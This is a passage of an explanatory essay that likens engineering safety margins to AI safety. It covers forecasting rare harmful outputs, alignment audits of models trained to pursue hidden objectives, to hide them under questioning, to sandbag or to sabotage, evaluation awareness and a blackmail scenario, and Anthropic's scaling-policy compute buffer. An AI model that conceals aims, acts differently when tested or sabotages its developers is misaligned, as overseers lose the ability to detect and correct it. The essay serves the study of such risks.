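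We can use these errors to work out a margin. Jones and colleagues' forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, their standard deviation is about 0.68 orders of magnitude. A developer who wanted a reliability index of 3 would have to assume that the worst query is about a hundred times as likely to cause harm as forecast. For any forecast above 1%, the developer would have to assume that the worst query always causes harm. Even this margin may be too small, since some of the misses look larger than a bell curve would produce.

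The largest deployments in these experiments were about a thousand times the size of the test set. Widely used models answer billions of queries, so forecasting their failures from 1,000 test queries means extending the line by six orders of magnitude or more. The team expects the method to carry over because this makes the line on the plot only slightly longer. But they could not check forecasts in that range, and in one experiment the forecasts overestimated the true values by more as they extended further ahead. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, so the results do not show how well the method works when users change their behaviour.

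### Shared flaws and deliberate attacks

Copies of a model share their weights and therefore their flaws, so a second copy is no backup for the first. Even a partial overlap in the flaws of two safety checks removes most of the benefit of having both. Suppose each check misses one harmful answer in 1,000. If they fail independently, both will miss one in a million. If half of each check's misses come from a shared flaw, both will miss about one in 2,000.

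Using different software for the two checks helps less than one might expect. In the article reprinted by IEEE PSES, Leveson criticised aircraft makers for having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. Hardware engineers developed voting to handle random breakdowns, but software fails because of design mistakes. Experiments cited by Littlewood showed that separately written versions do not fail independently, and estimating how far their failures overlap seems as hard as testing the combined system directly. Those experiments used conventional programs, so they cannot show how many flaws AI models share, though models trained on much the same text may well share some.

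When people attack a model deliberately, its failure rate is a poor guide to the danger. Powder gas presses on the whole bore wherever the cavity is, but a person who wants a harmful answer can try thousands of wordings, keep the ones that come closest and improve them. A flaw that only one ordinary request in a billion would trigger hardly matters in random use, but once someone finds the wording, anyone can copy it. An attacker can also repeat a request, and one that works 1% of the time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. By the same calculation, a developer who sees no failures in 300 random tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

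The forecasts of Jones and colleagues include the effect of many attempts, but they do not cover attackers who change their queries in response to the model's answers. A certified radius covers such attackers, but only for tiny changes to one input. The National Academies found that researchers had not got accuracy much above 70% on RobustBench, a standard test of image classifiers in which attackers may make only small changes to an image.

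### Which of these problems more testing can reduce

More tests of the same kind reduce the uncertainty that comes from a small sample. Ten times as many tests without a failure lower the plausible failure rate tenfold, and forecasts from larger test sets are more accurate. But they cannot correct a sample that does not resemble real use. For that, a developer needs requests from actual users, gathered in a limited release or by monitoring the model after launch. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment, as a warning that the model is getting close to a harmful answer.

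Searching for failures on purpose can find flaws that random tests would miss. But Jones and colleagues point out that testers may find failures too rare to matter in practice, or search in the wrong place and miss the ones that do matter. A clean result is hard to turn into a number, because the next attacker may search better. One advantage over finding a cavity in a gun is that a successful repair can be applied to every copy of the network at once.

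However, repairs bring diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini analysed a military control program whose developers fixed it after each failure. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times as long as the program would now run, on average, before failing again. After 130 failures, it was 70 times as long. Frequent faults show up first, and the rest take longer and longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers need a new run of tests without failures before they can trust the repaired program as much as the old one. The need for new tests is greater with a language model, because retraining it to remove one flaw can change its behaviour elsewhere.

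Finally, more tests do little to check the assumptions behind a forecast. A developer who relies on a forecast must assume that the test queries represent real use, that the line continues beyond the tested range, that graders recognise harmful answers, and that the model behaves in tests as it does in service. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) calculates that an argument with seven independent, necessary parts needs 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall. By the same calculation, 95% confidence in each of the four assumptions here would give about 81% confidence in the forecast.

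## Looking inside the model: audits for hidden objectives

A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test will pass any number of ordinary tests. Aircraft manufacturers X-ray castings to learn more than a load test can show, and regulators often let them use less metal in return. Before a developer could justify a smaller safety margin by inspecting its model, it would have to know how often the inspection finds a flaw that is there. Nobody knows which ordinary models have hidden aims, so researchers train a flaw into a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is.

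### A model with a planted aim

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model a hidden objective. Developers often train language models using a reward model, a second program that scores their answers. If the scoring favours the wrong things, the language model can learn habits that score well but do not help users. Marks and colleagues wanted a model that had information about such scoring errors, exploited them and did not admit it.

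*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the training worked. The team first trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. The team then used examples and rewards to teach the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal why.

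Holding back five preferences made it possible to check whether the model had learned a general aim or just 47 separate habits. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. Their model also began acting on the held-back preferences, which suggests it had learned a general aim. They then had Claude interrogate the model and trained the model to answer evasively. After this training, it almost never confessed, even when the interrogator already knew the secret.

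*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four human teams examined the original model without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained it, and that three found its hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only converse with it. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the interpretability tools that worked on this model helped auditors trace its odd behaviour back to the training documents that caused it.

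Some tricks needed no access to the model's internals. Marks and colleagues got the model to write the user's next message instead of its own, and 1.2% of these messages revealed something about the reward model's preferences. When the model wrote about the assistant in the third person, 11.4% of the texts did. Neither trick worked on the Llama version, so they may depend on small details of how the developer trained the model not to reveal these preferences.

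### How a sparse autoencoder works

The main inspection tool in the experiment was the sparse autoencoder. As a language model processes each word, every layer of the network produces a list of thousands of numbers called an activation. A single number in the list rarely means anything by itself, because the network spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that breaks an activation down into a few recognisable patterns, called features. In a common version, researchers build and use it as follows:

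1. They run the model on a large body of text and save the activations, h, from one layer.
2. They train an encoder to turn each h into a much longer list of feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, none of them negative. A decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up one fixed pattern d for each feature: h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …
3. The training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty, λ(f₁ + f₂ + …). The penalty pushes most strengths to zero, so only a few features are active at a time.
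4. For each feature, a person or another model reads the passages where it is strongest and gives it a label, such as "chocolate in recipes".
5. An auditor then runs the suspect model and looks at which labelled features are active.

In the Llama version, one feature was active when the model quoted a country's population for no reason, added needless decimal places or recommended films. It was also active on the invented Oxford documents, which linked these habits to a common source. But in the original Llama, the same feature responded mostly to chemistry and technology. The researchers who picked it out also already knew the hidden objective, and they were unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditor who didn't.

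An autoencoder can only show features it has learned. When AI agents later audited the Marks model, they succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the model's own training data and failed with one trained without the Oxford documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the successful one may have been mostly a complicated way of searching for incriminating documents. Such a search would be of little use against a flaw that didn't come from any particular document.

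### Audits by AI agents

A team of people can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, reports that a single agent found the aim in 13% of attempts. The agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, so Anthropic ran many at once and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Four fully independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would have reached about the same rate, so the agents were probably missing the aim for similar reasons. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, which may have inflated the result.

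These agents could search the training data. In 2026 Anthropic gave agents without that access a different tool, the natural language autoencoder. It uses two copies of the model under inspection. One turns an activation into a short passage of text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards passages that make the rebuilt activation accurate. Agents with this tool found the hidden objective in 12–15% of attempts, while agents with other tools found it in under 3%.

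The passages sometimes contain invented details, because the training does not check whether they are true. Results also depend on which layer the researchers read. An autoencoder trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint produced passages that mentioned reward models, but one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through did not. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims and combined readings from several layers. They also found that longer training made the tool worse at some auditing tasks.

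Finding the hidden aim in one attempt out of seven would be acceptable if attempts took few resources and somebody could recognise the right answer. A grader already knows the answer when the flaw was planted, but the developer of a real model would have to investigate every report, including those from attempts that had found nothing real.

### Fifty-six planted flaws

Testing auditors on one hidden aim gives little evidence of how often they would find others. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues therefore built 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, including flattery, made-up citations and a slant towards Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per attempt,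 and one correct guess counted as success.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised the rate to 58.0% by having a second AI write many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text, without looking inside the model. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, though in one group of models they helped the agent find a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts instead of 1. Altering the model's activations to make it more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the altered models often admitted to faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated.

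Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the flaw. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% for models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It was only 22.2% for models that had learned the same 14 behaviours from conversations and had the stronger training. The auditing agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a stronger one might do better on both groups.

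### Misses and false alarms

Every model in that benchmark had a planted flaw, so the results cannot show how often an auditor would accuse a clean model. Two other experiments included clean models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, asked auditors to pick out models that deliberately did badly on tests of ability. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work without trying to hide it.

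| Audit | Planted flaws found | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, human teams | One flaw, found by 3 of 4 teams | No clean models |
| Anthropic, AI agents on the same model | 13% of single attempts, 42% when pooled | No clean models |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, conversation only | 35.5% of attempts | No clean models |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | 58.0% of attempts | No clean models |
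| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues, person with AI agent | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

In the first phase of the UK game, the auditors cleared only one model, and it was one of the two they should have flagged. An opposing team had given the clean models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to provoke false alarms. Once the auditors could also retrain the models, they classified two of the five correctly. The test was harsh because the opposing team had designed the models to defeat the audit.

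The saboteurs were much easier to catch. The auditor correctly identified all five models, three saboteurs and two others, within two hours by reading transcripts from an AI agent that had tested their behaviour, without inspecting the models' activations. The agent's own reports and scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs, because evidence from single conversations got lost among thousands of others. The samples are very small. At 95% confidence, catching all three saboteurs is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%, and raising no false alarms on the other two models is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

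### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

An inspector can test X-ray equipment on a plate drilled with holes of known sizes and note the smallest one that shows up. This works for voids because the image records how much metal the rays passed through, regardless of whether a drill or a gas bubble made the gap. In language models, how a flaw got there matters a great deal, since the same 14 behaviours were more than twice as easy to find in one group of models as in another. Flaws that arise in ordinary training get there in yet another way, and nobody knows how easy that makes them to find.

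Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues point out that training on a narrow task changes a small and readable part of the model, while a natural flaw may be more spread out. Researchers also sometimes know where to look. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a sparse-autoencoder method that ranked the right feature first in all six tests, which used planted aims such as promoting a fictional dessert. But the method compared text in which the aim appeared with text in which it did not, which an auditor could not do without already knowing the aim.

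Planting a flaw clumsily can also make an auditing tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that some planted flaws had damaged models' ordinary conversation, making them repeat themselves. They examined 19 models with planted flaws using the logit lens, which turns an activation from the middle of the network directly into likely next words. The lens revealed more about the planted behaviour in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76.

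An auditor with internal access may also be finding things they could have learned just by questioning the model. *Pando* (2026) tests this with models that follow a hidden decision rule and explain their decisions honestly, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were honest, questioning worked at least as well as every internal method. Internal access helped only when the method picked out the features the decision depended on.

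The most direct test used flaws that nobody had planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in models' answers to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the same error in only 1 of 30.

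The team then asked a separate AI to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. It did no better with sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders or a third activation-reading tool than with the conversation alone. All three tools had helped in earlier games with planted flaws. Their output usually included references to both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other.

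Tools that look inside the model have helped with some natural flaws. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian or other languages. Natural language autoencoders suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was not English. This led Anthropic to training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not. The developers already knew about the flaw and used the tool to find its cause, whereas safety auditors must first discover the flaw.

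Anthropic also used the tool to look for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The passages showed signs of it on 26% of problems in a popular coding test, but in less than 1% of the ordinary conversations examined. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed that the measure fell when they made tests more realistic, though some of the differences were small. They warn against treating the measure as a probability. In a test where Claude could blackmail an engineer, the tool detected awareness less often than Claude openly stated it, apparently because the researchers had read activations at only 50 points in each long answer.

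### What a clean audit would have to show

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous hidden aim. Let d be the share of such aims that an audit detects and f the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. After a clean audit, the chance that the aim is there anyway is

0.1(1 − d) ÷ (0.1(1 − d) + 0.9(1 − f))

| Detection rate d | False-alarm rate f | Chance of a hidden aim after a clean audit |
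|---|---|---|
| 22% | 0 | 8.0% |
| 58% | 0 | 4.5% |
| 91% | 0 | 1.0% |
| 91% | 50% | 2.0% |

The first two detection rates come from the 56-model benchmark, and the assumption of no false alarms is generous. At a 22% detection rate, a clean audit barely lowers the chance that the model has a dangerous aim. To reduce that chance tenfold, an audit would have to catch about 91% of dangerous aims. Finding 32 planted flaws out of 32 would demonstrate at least that rate with 95% confidence. The main obstacle is that the developer would also have to show that the planted flaws were at least as hard to find as natural ones, and that the auditors would still find them in a model that behaved differently under test.

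Auditors could also work out the rarest behaviour they can detect, much like the smallest flaw an X-ray can show. They would plant the same behaviour so that it appears in one answer in 10, then one in 100, then one in 1,000. There is a hint of such a limit in the sabotage experiment, where the auditor caught models that openly sabotaged less than 1% of ordinary users' coding work. Detection depends on how the model was made, so a developer would probably have to repeat the exercise for each new generation.

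Some researchers think audits are already informative. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that Anthropic's audit would catch a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage the company, and Anthropic relies partly on such audits to claim that the risk is low. Treutlein and colleagues add that a real saboteur would have stood out more than the ones in their test, because the clean models they used misbehaved more than publicly released Claude models do. In a post about their results, Karvonen and colleagues defend internal tools on the grounds that no other method gives evidence about a model's internal states. Most of the behaviours they studied were simple, and they say the tools may work better on sophisticated ones, such as writing code to fool a grader. They would still treat claims about causes as only suggestive until an experiment confirms them.

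These arguments are stronger when an audit finds something than when it finds nothing. If a tool suggests that a model is hiding something, the developer can look for the training data responsible or change the prompt and see what happens. A clean result gives the developer nothing similar to check. A larger blind test with the same success rate as the sabotage experiment could justify relaxing some precautions against open sabotage. The developer would still need its full margin against a model that conceals what it is doing.

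## Anthropic's training-compute buffer, 2023 to 2026

A developer that cannot find a model's hidden flaws can still keep the model well short of the abilities that would make those flaws catastrophic. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic aimed for a sixfold safety margin in training compute. This is the closest an AI developer has come to setting a figure comparable to the wall thickness of a gun. Anthropic dropped the number in October 2024 because it had no reliable way to measure the margin.

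### The 2023 rules

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2, for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but posed no real risk of catastrophe yet. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. A model also counted as level 3 if extra training costing less than 1% of the original training would give it these abilities, since a thief might do that training. Anthropic promised to strengthen its security before training a level 3 model, and its protections against misuse before releasing one.

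To keep this promise, the company had to know when a model in training was getting close to level 3. Models come in discrete sizes, and a thorough evaluation takes time, so a model could pass the level before anyone noticed. Anthropic adopted two rules to prevent this:

- Evaluators would test for the next level's abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. They would also test every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.
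- They would design the tests to trigger early, with a buffer of about six. A model that set off a test should still need roughly six times its effective compute to become dangerous.

Effective compute is roughly the compute it would have taken to train a model without any improvements in training methods. If a new method halves the number of operations needed for a given result, a model trained with it on 10²⁵ operations has an effective compute of 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

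If a model triggered a test before the security measures were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. It could write new tests if the old ones turned out too cautious. If the model had already passed the next level, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

### How much of the margin the interval uses up

If a model becomes dangerous at effective compute D, the tests trigger at D/6. If a model falls just short of the trigger and its developer next tests it after a fourfold increase in effective compute, it will be at 4D/6, still below D by a factor of 1.5. On a logarithmic scale, the growth between tests has used up 77% of the margin. The remaining factor of 1.5 has to cover any continued training during the evaluation, under-elicitation and error in setting the trigger.

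That leaves little room for error. Suppose evaluators typically misjudge the position of D by a factor of two in either direction, and treat that as one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale. The same arithmetic that set safety factors for castings then gives these worst cases, in which the model has only just missed the trigger:

| Growth before the next test | Margin left | Chance that the model is already dangerous |
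|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | about 1 in 200 |
| Twofold | 3 | about 1 in 18 |
| Fourfold | 1.5 | about 1 in 4 |

For a reliability index of 3 with a margin of 1.5, the evaluators would have to know D to within about 14%. Most models would have more margin than the worst case, because they would reach the trigger somewhere between two tests. Anthropic expected that higher safety levels might require a test at every doubling, which would double the margin.

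### Why six?

The only reason the policy gives for the buffer's size is that it had to be larger than the fourfold interval so that training could continue safely during the evaluations. This rules out a buffer of three, but it doesn't favour six over five or ten. Armstrong's rule of one calibre for a bronze gun wasn't calculated either, but founders had two centuries of burst guns to learn from. Anthropic had no failures to work from, because nobody had trained a level 3 model.

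To establish a sixfold buffer by experiment, a developer could train a series of models with increasing effective compute and give them the same tests. It would plot the scores against effective compute, extend the line to the score that marks a dangerous model, and set the trigger at the score expected with a sixth of the effective compute at that point. Extending the line is risky because an ability may improve suddenly. The hardest part is knowing which test score corresponds to real danger.

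In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. It could not make such predictions confidently with its techniques, so its staff had relied on observation and rough forecasts. Some evaluations had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as picking the best of several answers or letting the model reason in writing first. Anthropic considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might be needed later.

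The smoothness argument is reasonable for models well below the trigger, as Anthropic believed its models were. But the company had promised a sixfold buffer and, in at least one domain, did not know how large its buffer was. Gaps in elicitation made this worse, because under-elicitation uses up the same buffer.

### Versions 2.0 to 3.4

| Version | When a full assessment was due | Margin below the dangerous level |
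|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Fourfold growth in effective compute, or three months | About sixfold |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Fourfold growth, or six months of improvements after training | No number; a case that the model is far enough below |
| 2.2, May 2025 | As in 2.0 | As in 2.0 |
| 3.4, July 2026 | A risk report every three to six months; no compute trigger | No number |

According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company dropped the sixfold buffer in Version 2.0 because specific methods go out of date and "the science of evaluations is not currently mature enough" to predict the precise buffer needed. Evaluators instead had to estimate informally how further training and research would affect a model's results. The company also extended the testing interval from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed its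 teams to test often rather than well.

The longer interval made the buffer easier to use up. Under the old buffer, using up the remaining factor of 1.5 within three months would have required better fine-tuning and tools to improve models fivefold a year, measured in compute. Over six months, a 2.25-fold improvement a year is enough.

Version 2.0 also shifted the burden of proof. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required evaluators to show that a model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold unless techniques for enhancing trained models advanced surprisingly fast. If they could not, the company would act as though the model had crossed the threshold, as it did with one model in 2025. The advantage over a fixed factor of six is that safeguards apply earlier when evaluators know less, much as an aircraft manufacturer must usually use a higher casting factor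 if it inspects a casting less thoroughly. The disadvantage is that outsiders can no longer check the margin against a stated figure, and Anthropic's staff decide when a model is far enough below the threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced the whole structure in February 2026. Anthropic explained that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It therefore separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it recommended for the whole industry, and put most of the strict requirements in the recommendations. The fourfold interval appeared in version 2.2 but is missing from version 3.4. The changelog entries for versions 3.1 to 3.4 do not mention it, so Anthropic probably removed it in the February rewrite. The company now publishes a separate analysis when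 it releases a "significantly more capable" model, but gives no numerical threshold for that phrase.

Anthropic still uses effective compute in a footnote on its threshold for automated AI research. It would consider the threshold crossed if, among other things, AI helped to double the rate of progress. In the footnote's example, a year of normal progress triples both compute and efficiency, a ninefold gain. At double speed, the gain would be 81-fold. Anthropic has revised this threshold twice since February and concedes that it is hard to apply. It adds that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible, with less demanding safeguards. Such thresholds would restore some of the early warning that the 2023 buffer was meant to give.

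Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of these policies in 2023, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one aim was to make companies work urgently on safeguards. A company that could not train models beyond a certain ability without them would have a reason to hurry. The research organisation GovAI gave the new version a mixed review in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Its researchers prefer honesty about constraints to commitments that a company will not keep. They welcome the new reports, though these still rely largely on the company's own account. They also worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their promises.

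GovAI's point about honesty also applies to the sixfold buffer, since Anthropic could not show that it was keeping to it. Engineers usually raise the safety factor when they doubt their strength figures, but raising the buffer to tenfold would have done little good while nobody could say how far the trigger was from the danger. The stronger criticism is that Anthropic did not replace the buffer with another measurable margin.

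Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current as of 2 December 2026. It plans to publish a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### Early warnings at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Other developers have similar frameworks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, a developer under these frameworks specifies in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, then tests for those abilities.

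Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024 set the interval between tests at a sixfold increase in effective compute and three months of fine-tuning progress. It called for "early warning evaluations" with an adequate buffer but did not give the buffer's size. Anthropic's sixfold buffer would have been too small for this interval, since a model that just missed the trigger would reach the dangerous level by the next test.

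OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. The April 2025 version relies on indicator thresholds, which are scores on automated tests that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous level of ability. Neither version set a compute buffer. An indicator threshold provides a margin only if a model reaches it before becoming dangerous, so OpenAI has the same calibration problem that Anthropic had.

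### Why a margin in raw compute runs out

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer who stayed at a sixth of the dangerous amount of raw compute would lose the whole margin in about a year without using any more compute. Effective compute was meant to correct for this by counting better methods as extra compute. A margin measured in effective compute keeps its meaning as methods improve, but a developer can still use it up within months.

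| Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to grow fourfold | Time to grow sixfold |
|---|---|---|
| 6-fold (the efficiency gains alone) | 9 months | 12 months |
| 9-fold (Anthropic's example of normal progress) | 8 months | 10 months |
| 81-fold (the same example at double speed) | 4 months | 5 months |

Laws that set thresholds by raw compute have this problem too. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He warned that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law SB 53, and since June it has recommended 10²⁵. The company thinks it trains more efficiently than its competitors,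 so the lower threshold may affect it more than most. If efficiency keeps growing sixfold a year, the tenfold reduction will offset only about 15 months of progress.

Outsiders also find raw compute hard to estimate. In a forum thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov had put the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. After the disclosure, Nesov revised the estimate, assuming the true figure was about a quarter of that. A fourfold error is as large as the interval between tests in the 2023 policy. Nesov also pointed out that McCandlish had said "most" models, so the largest ones may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

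### How hard effective compute is to estimate

Anthropic suggested in 2023 that it could track effective compute through a model's loss, the measure of how badly it predicts text. In outline, the method works like this:

1. Choose a fixed training method and use it to train models of several sizes.
2. Measure each model's loss on text that it did not see in training, and plot loss against compute.
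3. Train a new model with improved methods and measure its loss on the same text.
4. Find the point on the old curve with the same loss, and read off the compute. This is the new model's effective compute.

The curve of loss against compute is usually very shallow. If loss is inversely proportional to the twentieth root of compute, four times the compute lowers the loss by 6.7%, and six times lowers it by 8.6%. A 2% error in measuring the loss would then change the estimate of effective compute by a factor of about 1.5, which is the policy's entire margin in the worst case. For a frontier model, the developer must also extend the curve far beyond the sizes anyone trained with the old method.

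Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss reflects how well a raw model compresses text. Reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for tasks like solving science problems and writing working code, does not affect it. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to a November 2026 proposal by Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Under his proposal, no developer would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models reached an agreed milestone.

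Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

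o3 has about the same effective compute as GPT-4o when measured by loss, so only the three-month rule, not the fourfold trigger of 2023, would have led to a new test. Version 2.2 handled this better because it measured the fourfold increase with automated tests in areas relevant to the risks. Three successive Claude Sonnet models, 3.5 to 3.7, also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

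Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. A safety margin needs the upper bound. A model with a very low loss is probably capable enough to worry about, but one with a higher loss is not necessarily safe. A limit on loss alone could also encourage developers to train smaller models and apply more reinforcement learning to them, which Kaplan thinks may be less safe.

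Loss can also mislead in the other direction. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Measures of ability did not speed up to match, and researchers disagree about why. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss had changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. Mowshowitz still considers loss a useful measure alongside others. Unlike raw compute, it does reflect better training methods.

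### Would a capability score work better?

Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measurements: a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors inside the companies would check the results. The speedup is difficult to estimate even with inside access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot evaluate it.

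The capability score comes from item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, it puts models and tests on one scale, so developers can score a model without giving it every test. In a common form of the method, a model of ability c passes a task of difficulty d with probability

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a(c − d)))

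where a describes how sharply success depends on ability. A model whose ability matches the difficulty passes half the time.

This is closer to what a safety margin should measure, because it includes the gains from reinforcement learning. But the formula uses only the difference c − d, so adding 100 points to every model and every task would not change any prediction. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and the ratio of two scores is meaningless. A developer could set a margin of, say, 15 points below a dangerous model, but could not set a safety factor of six.

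A general score can also hide a particular danger, since a model with an average total may be unusually good at biology. And the developer would still have to find the score at which a model becomes dangerous, which Anthropic could not do for effective compute.

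## Safeguards and delays adopted when danger could not be ruled out

In May 2025, Anthropic's evaluators could not tell whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's capability threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic released the model with the protections it had designed for models above the threshold. OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent in July. In November 2026, Anthropic used a delay as its safety margin instead, postponing training of its next model by at least six weeks.

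### Why Anthropic could not clear Claude Opus 4

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for stronger protections if it can significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below this threshold not to need them but had improved on some biological tasks. The company then decided to prepare the stronger protections for its next top model, whether or not tests had shown a need for them.

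Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the most direct test, in which groups of eight to ten paid participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The primer *Claude 4* reports average scores of 25% ± 13 points without Claude and 63% ± 13 points with Opus 4, a ratio of 2.53. Anthropic had set the highest acceptable ratio at 2.8. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, had a ratio of 1.70.

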